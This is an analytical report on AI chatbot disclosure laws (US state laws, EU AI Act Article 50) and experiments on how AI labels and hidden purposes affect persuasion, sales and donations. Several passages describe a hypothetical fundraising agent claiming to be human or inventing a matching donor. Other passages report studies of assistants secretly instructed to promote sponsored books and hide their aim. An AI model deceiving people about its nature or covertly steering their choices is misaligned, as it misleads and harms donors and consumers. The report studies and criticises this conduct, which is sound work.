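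Utah also addresses blame more directly than the other states. Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025), anyone accused of violating the consumer laws that the division enforces cannot use as a defence that generative AI "made the violative statement". If Ella's promise about the ward broke one of those laws, the university could not blame the software. The provision doesn't supply intent where another law requires it, so fraud claims would still face the difficulty that *Madigan* creates. Utah's rules may also be short-lived, since the state's AI policy act will be repealed in July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

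### Laws on companion chatbots

Most of the newest state laws concern chatbots that people use for companionship. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026, New York has had a similar law since November 2025, and Washington's takes effect in January 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) also lists Idaho, which passed one in April. These laws typically require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

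California's definition is fairly wide, though legislators did not have fundraising agents in mind. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* quotes it as covering chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by being able "to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Givzey's agents arguably sustain such a relationship, because they write to the same people for months.

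A court would probably still treat such an agent as a fundraising tool. Washington's law excludes systems used only for customer service or productivity, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), and a university would claim a similar purpose. That claim becomes less convincing as the agent spends more time on friendly conversation between requests.

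Colorado passed a broader AI law whose disclosure duty is not limited to companion chatbots. Orrick's April review gave June 30, 2026 as the effective date of the law's main provisions, but MultiState, in *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, expected legislators to amend the law during the 2026 session.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule applies whether or not anyone is buying anything, so it covers requests for donations. Systems already in use had no grace period.

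A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Ella's provider would normally be the software vendor. The university would be a "deployer", which the Act defines as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. A university would be the provider if it built its own agent, or if it modified a vendor's system and launched the result under its own name, although calling the agent Wren or Scarlet probably isn't enough of a modification.

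The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider must keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it. If a university employee deleted "I am an AI" from Ella's instructions, EU regulators would probably start with the vendor. The vendor would therefore be wise to put the disclosure where customers can't remove it.

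The rule also covers providers outside the EU if people use the system's output there. An American vendor whose agent texts alumni at French phone numbers would have to comply. The guidelines make some allowance for use that a foreign provider could not foresee, which might cover a text that an alumna from Ohio reads while on holiday in the EU.

The rule applies no matter who starts the conversation, or whether it takes place by phone, email or chat. It doesn't cover messages that staff properly review and send as their own, but an agent isn't exempt just because a human could step in. Illinois Tech's agent, whose emails nobody approves in advance, would count as interacting with people directly.

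The guidelines add that AI agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". That would have improved the AI Village donation page, which named no operator. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI, so a court might not accept the addition. The guidelines also do not require agents to disclose their purpose. Ella would have to name the university but not reveal that it had set her up to obtain monthly gifts.

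#### When the AI is obvious

Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where the average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". One of its examples is a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

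A fundraising agent could hardly ever qualify for the exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. According to the guidelines, providers cannot rely on it if the system's users include vulnerable consumers, such as the elderly, for whom the AI would be less obvious. Almost any alumni list includes such people. A message signed "Ella" also looks like one from a human fundraiser, and knowing that chatbots exist does not make it obvious that an AI sent it.

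#### How often to disclose

People must receive the notice by their first interaction, in a form they are unlikely to miss. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the software an "assistant". Ella's original introduction as the university's "AI engagement officer" would probably meet this requirement. The guidelines let providers choose the wording, though researchers have tested how an Article 50 label affects people.

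The guidelines are less clear about an agent that writes every month. Under one passage, a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually suffice, but another calls for a notice at the start of each interactive session. A birthday greeting six months after the introduction might count as a new session or as part of an old one. An agent will probably need to remind people that it is an AI if they are elderly or might become emotionally attached to it. It must also say so when asked, or when the person seems confused about what it is. For a fundraiser writing to retired alumni, the safest choice is to identify the AI in every message.

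Deployers have to label deepfakes, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that these can include realistic images of people who could plausibly exist. The university might therefore have to label a lifelike video avatar presented as a member of the alumni staff, even though the vendor owes the duty for Ella's texts.

#### Penalties

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a vendor with turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000. The Act separately bans certain manipulative AI, so a conversation with a correct label can still be unlawful.

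### The same chat under five laws

Suppose Ella doesn't mention AI in her first text. She introduces herself as "Ella from the alumni office" and asks the nurse for $100. After hearing about the ward, the nurse writes, "Am I talking to a real person?" and Ella says yes.

| Law | Must Ella disclose in her first text? | Must she answer the question truthfully? | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
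| California's bot law | No, because a gift is not a purchase | No | Public authorities; individuals only through other laws | Depends on the law used to enforce it |
| California's AB 1609, from 2027 | No | No | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |
| Maine | Only if a gift counts as trade or commerce | Same condition | Attorney general; consumers in limited cases | $1,000 per violation in an attorney general's case |
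| Utah | No | Only if a gift counts as a consumer transaction | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Yes | Yes | National authorities, including after a complaint | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

If Ella is selling a $100 ticket to the reunion dinner, the American answers change but the EU answer stays the same. Maine would require disclosure from the start, and Utah would require a truthful answer. California's bot law would still probably not apply, because Ella is texting, but it might if she had the same conversation in a chat window on the university's website.

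If Ella worked for a large retailer, AB 1609 would also apply, provided her job counted as customer service. California would then require the retailer's chatbot to identify itself as an AI to someone buying a kettle, while a university's agent could ask for a much larger sum without doing so.

### Existing consumer law

State attorneys general argue that they can act without any of these statutes. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that these officials increasingly use existing consumer protection, privacy and licensing laws against AI, and that those laws can apply whether a company uses conventional technology or a sophisticated model.

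They are probably right about Ella's answer to the nurse, because she lied while asking for money. California could pursue the university under its ban on misrepresentation in charity appeals even though the bot law doesn't apply, but *Madigan* left open what the university would need to have known.

The claim is weaker if Ella never mentions AI. An attorney general would have to show that her silence misled donors about something that mattered to them. Chappell and Koshy's survey offers some evidence, since about a third of donors said they would be less likely to give if they learned that a charity used AI. But the university could reply that most donors did not say this, and that the nurse's money went where she wanted. The main reason to have a specific disclosure law is that the state would not have to prove that silence misled donors about something important to them.

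### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, an executive order directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* reports that in February 2026 the White House urged Utah's legislators to abandon a proposed AI Transparency Act, calling it "unfixable". The bill was separate from Utah's existing disclosure law, which was already in force.

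An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would need to persuade a court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is too broad, because agencies can sometimes override state law with powers Congress has given them. But it is hard to see which existing power would let an agency override a chatbot's duty to identify itself in a sale.

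Congress could settle the matter but has not. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill to override some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

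Even that draft might not have pre-empted the chatbot laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as covering state laws related to AI development, while Maine and Utah regulate how businesses use chatbots. A state law modeled on Article 50(1), which tells developers how to design their systems, would have been more exposed. General laws against lying to donors would have been safest because they don't concern AI development.

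## Experiments on whether disclosing an AI changes what people do

Laws such as Maine's and Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act are based on the assumption that people care whether they are dealing with an AI. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court had to guess how donors would react to a disclosure. Researchers have since tested AI disclosure in sales calls, charity appeals and political conversations. The measured effects range from none to the loss of four in five sales.

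### Sales calls

The best-known and largest result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial firm to receive sales calls about loan renewals from chatbots or human workers. The calls were tightly structured. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones.

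When the bot said it was a bot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. For every 100 sales by the undisclosed bot, the disclosed bot would have made about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. Sales fell less among customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came later in the call. A seller in the EU could not delay disclosure to protect sales, because Article 50(1) requires the notice by the first interaction.

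A business could cite the 79.7% figure as proof that disclosure is a heavy burden, and a regulator could cite it as proof that customers care whether a machine is calling them. If disclosure had no effect, it would cost businesses little, but the state would have more trouble justifying the requirement.

A later experiment found a much smaller drop. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied calls from a voice chatbot to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Telling drivers at the start of the call that they were talking to a bot made them about 11% less likely to respond. The journal appears to have received the paper in 2022, judging by its manuscript number, so the bot was probably much less capable than current voice agents.

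Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words, which made it sound more human. Drivers became at least 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order, and the conversations lasted 24.9% longer. The filler words helped even when the bot had disclosed its identity. An operator could therefore comply with a disclosure law and still recover some of the lost responses by adding filler words to its agent's speech. However, the drivers had an unusually good reason to stay on the line, because the bot was offering them work rather than asking for money.

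### Charity appeals

Very few experiments have varied an AI label while asking for real donations. The clearest example is *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), in which 790 people each received $2 to chat with a bot that asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" beside each of the bot's messages, and the others saw "Jessie (bot)".

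About 45% donated, and the researchers report no significant effect of the label across the whole sample. Many people did not believe the label. Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)" at least ten times, 36.1% still said they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie".

The bot's messages contradicted the label. It reused sentences that people had written in earlier chats, so it could promise to donate its own money or tell a story about its brother. In one conversation it wrote about what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria". A reader could reasonably conclude from that message that the label was a mistake. California's failed AB 410 would have covered misleading messages like these as well as missing labels.

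Participants' beliefs about Jessie's identity seemed to matter more than the label. Those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to give. Among participants who believed the identity they were shown, the bot label reduced the odds of donating by about 40%. If half of those who thought Jessie was human donated, about 37% of those who knew it was a bot would have donated.

This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one. The researchers asked about Jessie's identity only after the conversation, and enjoying the chat may have made people more likely both to give and to think that Jessie was human. The same caution applies to the finding that people who saw only the name "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. If that pattern is real, hiding an AI hurts donations most among the people who notice it.

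Making a charity's bot more human-like does not reliably increase donations. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 76 students to donate to an animal rescue charity through its website's chatbot. Giving the bot a name, a picture and a backstory did not increase donations, and it made the students like the bot less. But more than 80% of the students pledged the whole $10 they might win in a raffle, so donations had little room to rise. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, a larger experiment with 360 people, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's overall personality did not affect decisions about donating. Neither experiment varied whether the bot disclosed that it was a bot.

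The most capable AI fundraiser tested so far raised much more than professionals did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The AI and the canvassers held text conversations with people who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

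The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the experiment shows how much an undisclosed AI can raise, but not how much less it would raise if it identified itself. The effect seems to have been brief. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting influence from either the AI or the canvassers.

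### An AI label and a purpose label

In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50(1) took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested the kind of notice the article requires. Each of 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Participants knew only that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

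The bot behaved the same way with everyone, but participants saw one of three versions of the page:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A card and a permanent banner saying that they were chatting with an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same AI label, plus the bot's goal and its instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label made no real difference, because a non-significant result on an ordinary test may only mean that the sample was too small. Before collecting data, they decided that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. Separate tests then ruled out both a fall and a rise of at least 3.7 points.

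The 3.7-point threshold was fairly generous, at almost 30% of the bot's whole effect, but the data were precise enough to meet a stricter one. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a plausible range of about two points either way. Even a two-point fall would have left the bot with more than four-fifths of its influence.

The label probably had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one. Participants did notice the label when it was there, since 97.8% of those who saw only the AI notice recalled it correctly.

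Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, reached a similar conclusion about written messages.

Disclosing the bot's purpose had a much larger effect. The fuller card warned participants that the bot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had orders to hide its goal. People who saw this card argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone did not change either of these views. A charity might worry more about people coming to see its methods this way than about losing one gift.

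The experiment can't show which part of the card caused the effect. Learning that a bot has orders to conceal its goal would annoy many people who don't mind persuasion. A law that required an agent to state its purpose, but not to publish its instructions, might have a smaller effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people became harder to persuade when they thought a chatbot was politically biased. That also suggests that people react more to an AI's goal than to the fact that it is an AI.

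The result is a poor guide to how much money a purpose label would cost a charity, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a donor has to pay. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI conversations increased petition signing and donations, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bot did, was among the best approaches for changing attitudes but the worst of eight approaches for getting people to sign.

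A label stating an AI's purpose would also add little when the AI openly asks for money. It matters more when the purpose is hidden, as it can be in shopping chats, where "Sponsored" labels are meant to reveal it.

### People who believe they are talking to a human

Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the AI, so the result can't show how disclosure affects people who would otherwise be fooled. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot argue with each of them against a conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew they were debating an AI, but the researchers led others to think their opponent was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

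To pass the bot off as a person, the researchers delayed its replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. The bot had the same instructions in both groups, but participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 points when they thought it was a person.

The gap may be exaggerated. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. If the doubters' confidence had fallen only as much as the AI group's, including them would have narrowed the gap from about 6 points to about 4.

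Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had run a similar experiment with 955 people. They described the bot either as an AI or as an "expert", without stating that the expert was human, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Only 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human in their comments afterwards, while 21% suspected an AI. The weaker deception could explain why the result differed, although Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded the people who had detected the AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results could also differ because health is more personal than most conspiracy theories, or because people have become warier of chatbots.

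Both experiments compared a truthful label with a misleading description, rather than with no disclosure. They are therefore most relevant to an agent that poses as a member of staff, like Ella, who says she is "from the alumni office". Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that posing as staff can make an agent more persuasive, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to do it. The result also supports rules against falsely claiming to be human, including the narrow rule that an agent must answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human.

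### A labelled agent on real shopping sites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a commercial sales agent that greets shoppers with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". The trial ran on live websites from May to September 2026. On 20 sites that already had staffed chat, it randomly offered visitors either Javo or the site's own staff. Of the visitors who wrote to Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a human.

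Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, so he has an interest in the result. The paper also gives two different margins for how far Javo could fall behind human staff and still count as their equal, 10% in the analysis plan and 7% in the results. Javo met both, because the plausible range for its performance ran from 5% worse than the staff to 6% better.

The more important limitation for disclosure is that the trial randomised who answered the shopper but not whether the AI identified itself, so it can't show what effect disclosure had. If Javo would have converted 14% of shoppers by posing as a person, then disclosure reduced its sales by about a fifth, but the trial would have produced the same figures.

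The comparison with staff also leaves out visitors who saw the greeting and decided not to talk to an AI. Tannenbaum acknowledges that Javo and the human staff may have attracted different kinds of shoppers. A separate comparison avoids this problem by counting every visitor, whether or not they used the chat. On 85 sites, visitors who were offered Javo spent 10% more on average than visitors to the same sites who saw no agent. An openly labelled AI can therefore still increase sales, even if an undisclosed one might increase them more.

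### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single explanation can be certain.

| Experiment | Setting | Did people know without a label? | How could they leave? | Effect of disclosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sales calls | Probably few did | Hang up | Purchases fell by more than 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Calls offering work | Unclear | Hang up | Responses fell by about 11% |
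| Shi and colleagues | Paid chats asking for donations | About two-thirds thought it was a bot | Exit after ten turns | No significant overall effect reported |
| Boissin and colleagues | Paid chats about doubtful beliefs | At least 21% of the "expert" group suspected an AI | Quit the study | No significant difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Paid chats about policies | Nearly all did | Exit after two rounds | No meaningful effect |
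| Ballot and colleagues | Paid chats about health conspiracies | No, after the researchers removed doubters | Quit the study | Persuasion fell by almost half |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably whether people recognised the AI without being told. A label can't change much if everyone has already recognised it, and the largest effects come from experiments in which most people probably hadn't. Long, instant replies make an AI easy to recognise. In other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while skilled debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, people rated it as more human-like.

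Fundraising texts are short, and people don't expect an instant reply to every text. A donor who gets a text signed "Ella" therefore has fewer clues that they're dealing with an AI than someone chatting with a bot in a survey does, so a label would tell the donor more.

**The era** of a study matters too, but the evidence is mixed on whether the effect is fading. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly to disclosure, so the effect might have faded as more people used chatbots. However, Ballot and colleagues found a large effect with a much newer model, and the donors in Chappell and Koshy's surveys don't seem to have become more accepting of AI as it became more familiar. The 79.7% figure is too old to predict today's effect, but it is too early to assume that the effect has disappeared.

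The effect of **the medium** is harder to isolate. Disclosure reduced responses or purchases in both phone experiments, and a natural voice gives people good reason to assume they are talking to a human. But both experiments took place in China and used older bots that initiated the calls. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with a current voice agent asking for donations.

An experiment could miss much of a label's effect if it gives people a reason to stay. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue with a survey that paid them. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, only 15 quit before the chat began. A donor, by contrast, loses nothing by hanging up on an unwanted call. Hang-ups do not fully explain the drop in purchases that Luo and colleagues found, because it remained after they accounted for hang-ups.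 But people who stay on the line can still cut the conversation short.

Donors can leave a text exchange even more easily, by never replying. An experiment that measures only conversations would miss every donor who deleted the message after seeing the words "AI engagement officer". It would also miss any who replied out of curiosity, as some of the AI Village's donors seem to have done.

A university could measure these reactions by randomly varying the label in its agent's first text and counting replies and gifts from everyone who received it. If 9% of donors replied to an unlabelled text, as in William & Mary's small trial, and 7% replied to a labelled one, the university would need about 2,900 donors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly six of Givzey's usual portfolios.

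Leaving out the AI label would break Givzey's policy and EU law. The company could instead have every agent disclose in its first message, then randomly choose which donors get a reminder in every later message. With more than 250 deployments, it has enough donors to learn whether people who enjoy Ella's birthday greetings feel differently when each greeting includes a reminder that she is an AI.

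## The bookshop experiment and the line between persuasion and manipulation

A shopper may know that an assistant is an AI without knowing that a company has instructed it to favour certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far such an assistant can steer people. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. A fifth of the titles each person saw were secretly sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those whose assistant was instructed to promote the sponsored books.

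### How the assistant steered readers

The assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It searched the catalogue for whatever the reader wanted and found five books at a time, one of them sponsored. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. A person choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

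| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

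Readers who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chat format made little difference by itself. Nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to persuade, and the five models performed about equally well. The persuading assistants praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's own tastes. They also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them in a single flat line. Underselling was more closely associated with success than praise was, but the researchers did not control which tactics the assistants used, so some readers may have been easier to persuade. Outright falsehoods were rare, so a rule that banned only false statements would have allowed most of this behaviour.

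In the labelled version, readers learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The published margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so the label may have helped a little. Even a 12-point fall would have left the chatbot far ahead of search. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study.

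By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their bot's influence by adding a label that revealed its goal and instructions. A "Sponsored" label marks one product but doesn't reveal that the assistant will talk down the other four. The assistants occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Assistants told to hide their aim toned down their tactics and persuaded fewer readers, but nearly twice as many readers still chose sponsored books with these assistants as with search. Only 14.6% of the readers who used them noticed any bias. A company worried about complaints might accept lower sales for a lower risk of getting caught.

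### The one-dollar offer

To test whether readers valued the books they had chosen or had merely gone along with the assistant, Salvi and colleagues let each reader keep the book or trade it for $1. The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction. A retailer could go further and argue that the assistants had harmed nobody.

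That goes too far. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two in three readers preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so most people in every group did not much want it. An offer made to people who are nearly indifferent can't reveal much harm. The assistant had also just told many of these readers that the book was wonderful. Keeping it shows that they believed the praise, but they couldn't know whether it was deserved until they read the book.

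The random choice of sponsored titles also kept the harm low, because a steered reader got a book as good, on average, as the one they would otherwise have chosen. A real company promotes what it most wants to sell, which might be a loan with poor terms.

The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose, identified the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuading assistant, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Since roughly 35% had kept their book the first time, about one in seven of them changed their minds. Some may have been annoyed at the deception rather than disappointed in the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they had not learned what they would have wanted to know from them.

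### Appeals written for a particular donor

Linking a book to the reader's tastes was one of the tactics associated with success in the bookshop. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested a similar tactic in requests for donations. Across two experiments, 1,300 Americans each read six short social media posts from cancer research charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 had written half the posts and people had written the rest, but the researchers did not tell readers which were which.

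The AI's posts raised slightly more than the human-written ones. In the first experiment, they each received an average of 14.2% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, even though the human writers were competing for $10 prizes. The gap was less than a third of a cent per post in both experiments. Every post competed for the same 10 cents, so part of the gap may be money that the AI's posts diverted from other charities. None of the human writers was a professional fundraiser.

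Each person saw some posts tailored to their age, sex, politics and religiosity, some generic posts, and some tailored to the wrong profile. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the first experiment, accurately tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, accurately tailored posts raised more than generic ones (13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1%), while wrongly tailored posts raised about as much as generic ones.

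In both experiments, people found the AI's wrongly tailored posts less persuasive than its generic ones, but wrong tailoring made no significant difference to their ratings of human-written posts. Perhaps the AI relied more heavily on the profile than the human writers did. A charity therefore has its own reasons to avoid wrongly tailored appeals, but much less reason to avoid accurate tailoring that exploits something painful in a donor's life.

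### Four legal tests

Unlike ordinary persuasion, manipulation deceives people or exploits a weakness instead of giving them reasons they could assess. The persuading assistant seems to meet that description, since readers could not weigh its advice properly without knowing its aim. But none of the main laws simply bans manipulation, and each has its own test.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect their choice. Leaving out a fact can count as deception. If a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

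The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a separate test for unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, but emotional distress ordinarily does not.

The commission has, however, acted against emotional pressure that came close to coercion. In the early 1970s it brought a case against a Washington dance studio that sold lesson packages costing thousands of dollars. According to Quimbee's *In re Arthur Murray Studio of Washington, Inc*, the studio gave out fake prizes, set up fake social clubs and collected personal facts about prospective students to use against them.

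Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But both bans apply only when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which excludes most small purchases and gifts.

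**EU unfair-practices law.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change what consumers decide to buy, whether or not they cause significant harm. It includes a blacklist of practices that are always unlawful. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would also ban online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

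The next table gives the likely results when a business uses one of four tactics to sell something. The results are often different when the request is for a donation.

| Tactic | FTC: deceptive? | FTC: unfair? | Article 5 of the AI Act | EU directive on unfair practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsor | Probably | If the losses are substantial | Only if significant harm is likely | Banned |
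| Invented urgency | Yes | If the losses are substantial | Only if significant harm is likely | Banned |
| Guilt fitted to a person's profile, with no false statement | No | Rarely | Unlikely to apply | Banned if it exploits a serious misfortune |
| A companion bot's affection, followed by a request to pay | If it misleads users about the bot or the payment | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### A hidden sponsor

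The bookshop assistant made few false claims, so a deception case would rest on what it left out. Nearly four in five readers with the persuading assistant noticed no bias, which is good evidence that the omission was likely to mislead. A retailer would argue that the omission was not material, since most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. But the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller intended it to affect people's choices. A written instruction to hide the assistant's aim would make that intent fairly easy to show.

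The commission is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a dishonest seller would lose repeat customers. An e-book fits that description, but the seller loses those customers only if they discover the dishonesty. Readers who never learn that the assistant steered them will blame the author if they dislike the book.

A "Sponsored" label would make a lawsuit harder to win but would not necessarily defeat it. The FTC considers the overall impression a message gives, and a formal disclaimer may not correct a deceptive one. The results for the labelled version suggest that many shoppers would not connect the label with the advice they were getting.

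An unfairness claim would be weak for e-books because the losses were small. It would be stronger for insurance or investments, where bad advice could cost someone thousands of dollars. Article 5 of the AI Act would also be more likely to apply to those products. The EU directive covers even e-books, because it bans sellers from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers.

A giving assistant could recommend causes in the same way, although charities don't usually compete on one shopping page. If a charity had paid for the recommendation, the donor would probably want to know, and the FTC could pursue the company behind the assistant.

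### Invented urgency

Suppose Ella tells the nurse that a donor will match her gift if she gives before midnight, but no such donor exists. This is the simplest of the four cases because the statement is false. It is also material, since doubling a gift is a strong reason to make one. A for-profit vendor could face an FTC deception claim, and California's ban on misrepresentation would cover the university.

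The EU directive's blacklist already bans falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. The Digital Fairness Act would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). These rules cover trade with consumers, so they would protect someone buying a ticket to the reunion dinner but probably not someone making a gift.

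If the matching donor exists and has agreed to the midnight deadline, the message is true even though the deadline is artificial. None of these laws requires a charity to explain that it chose the deadline to hurry people. A charity that announces another "final" deadline the following week is making a false statement.

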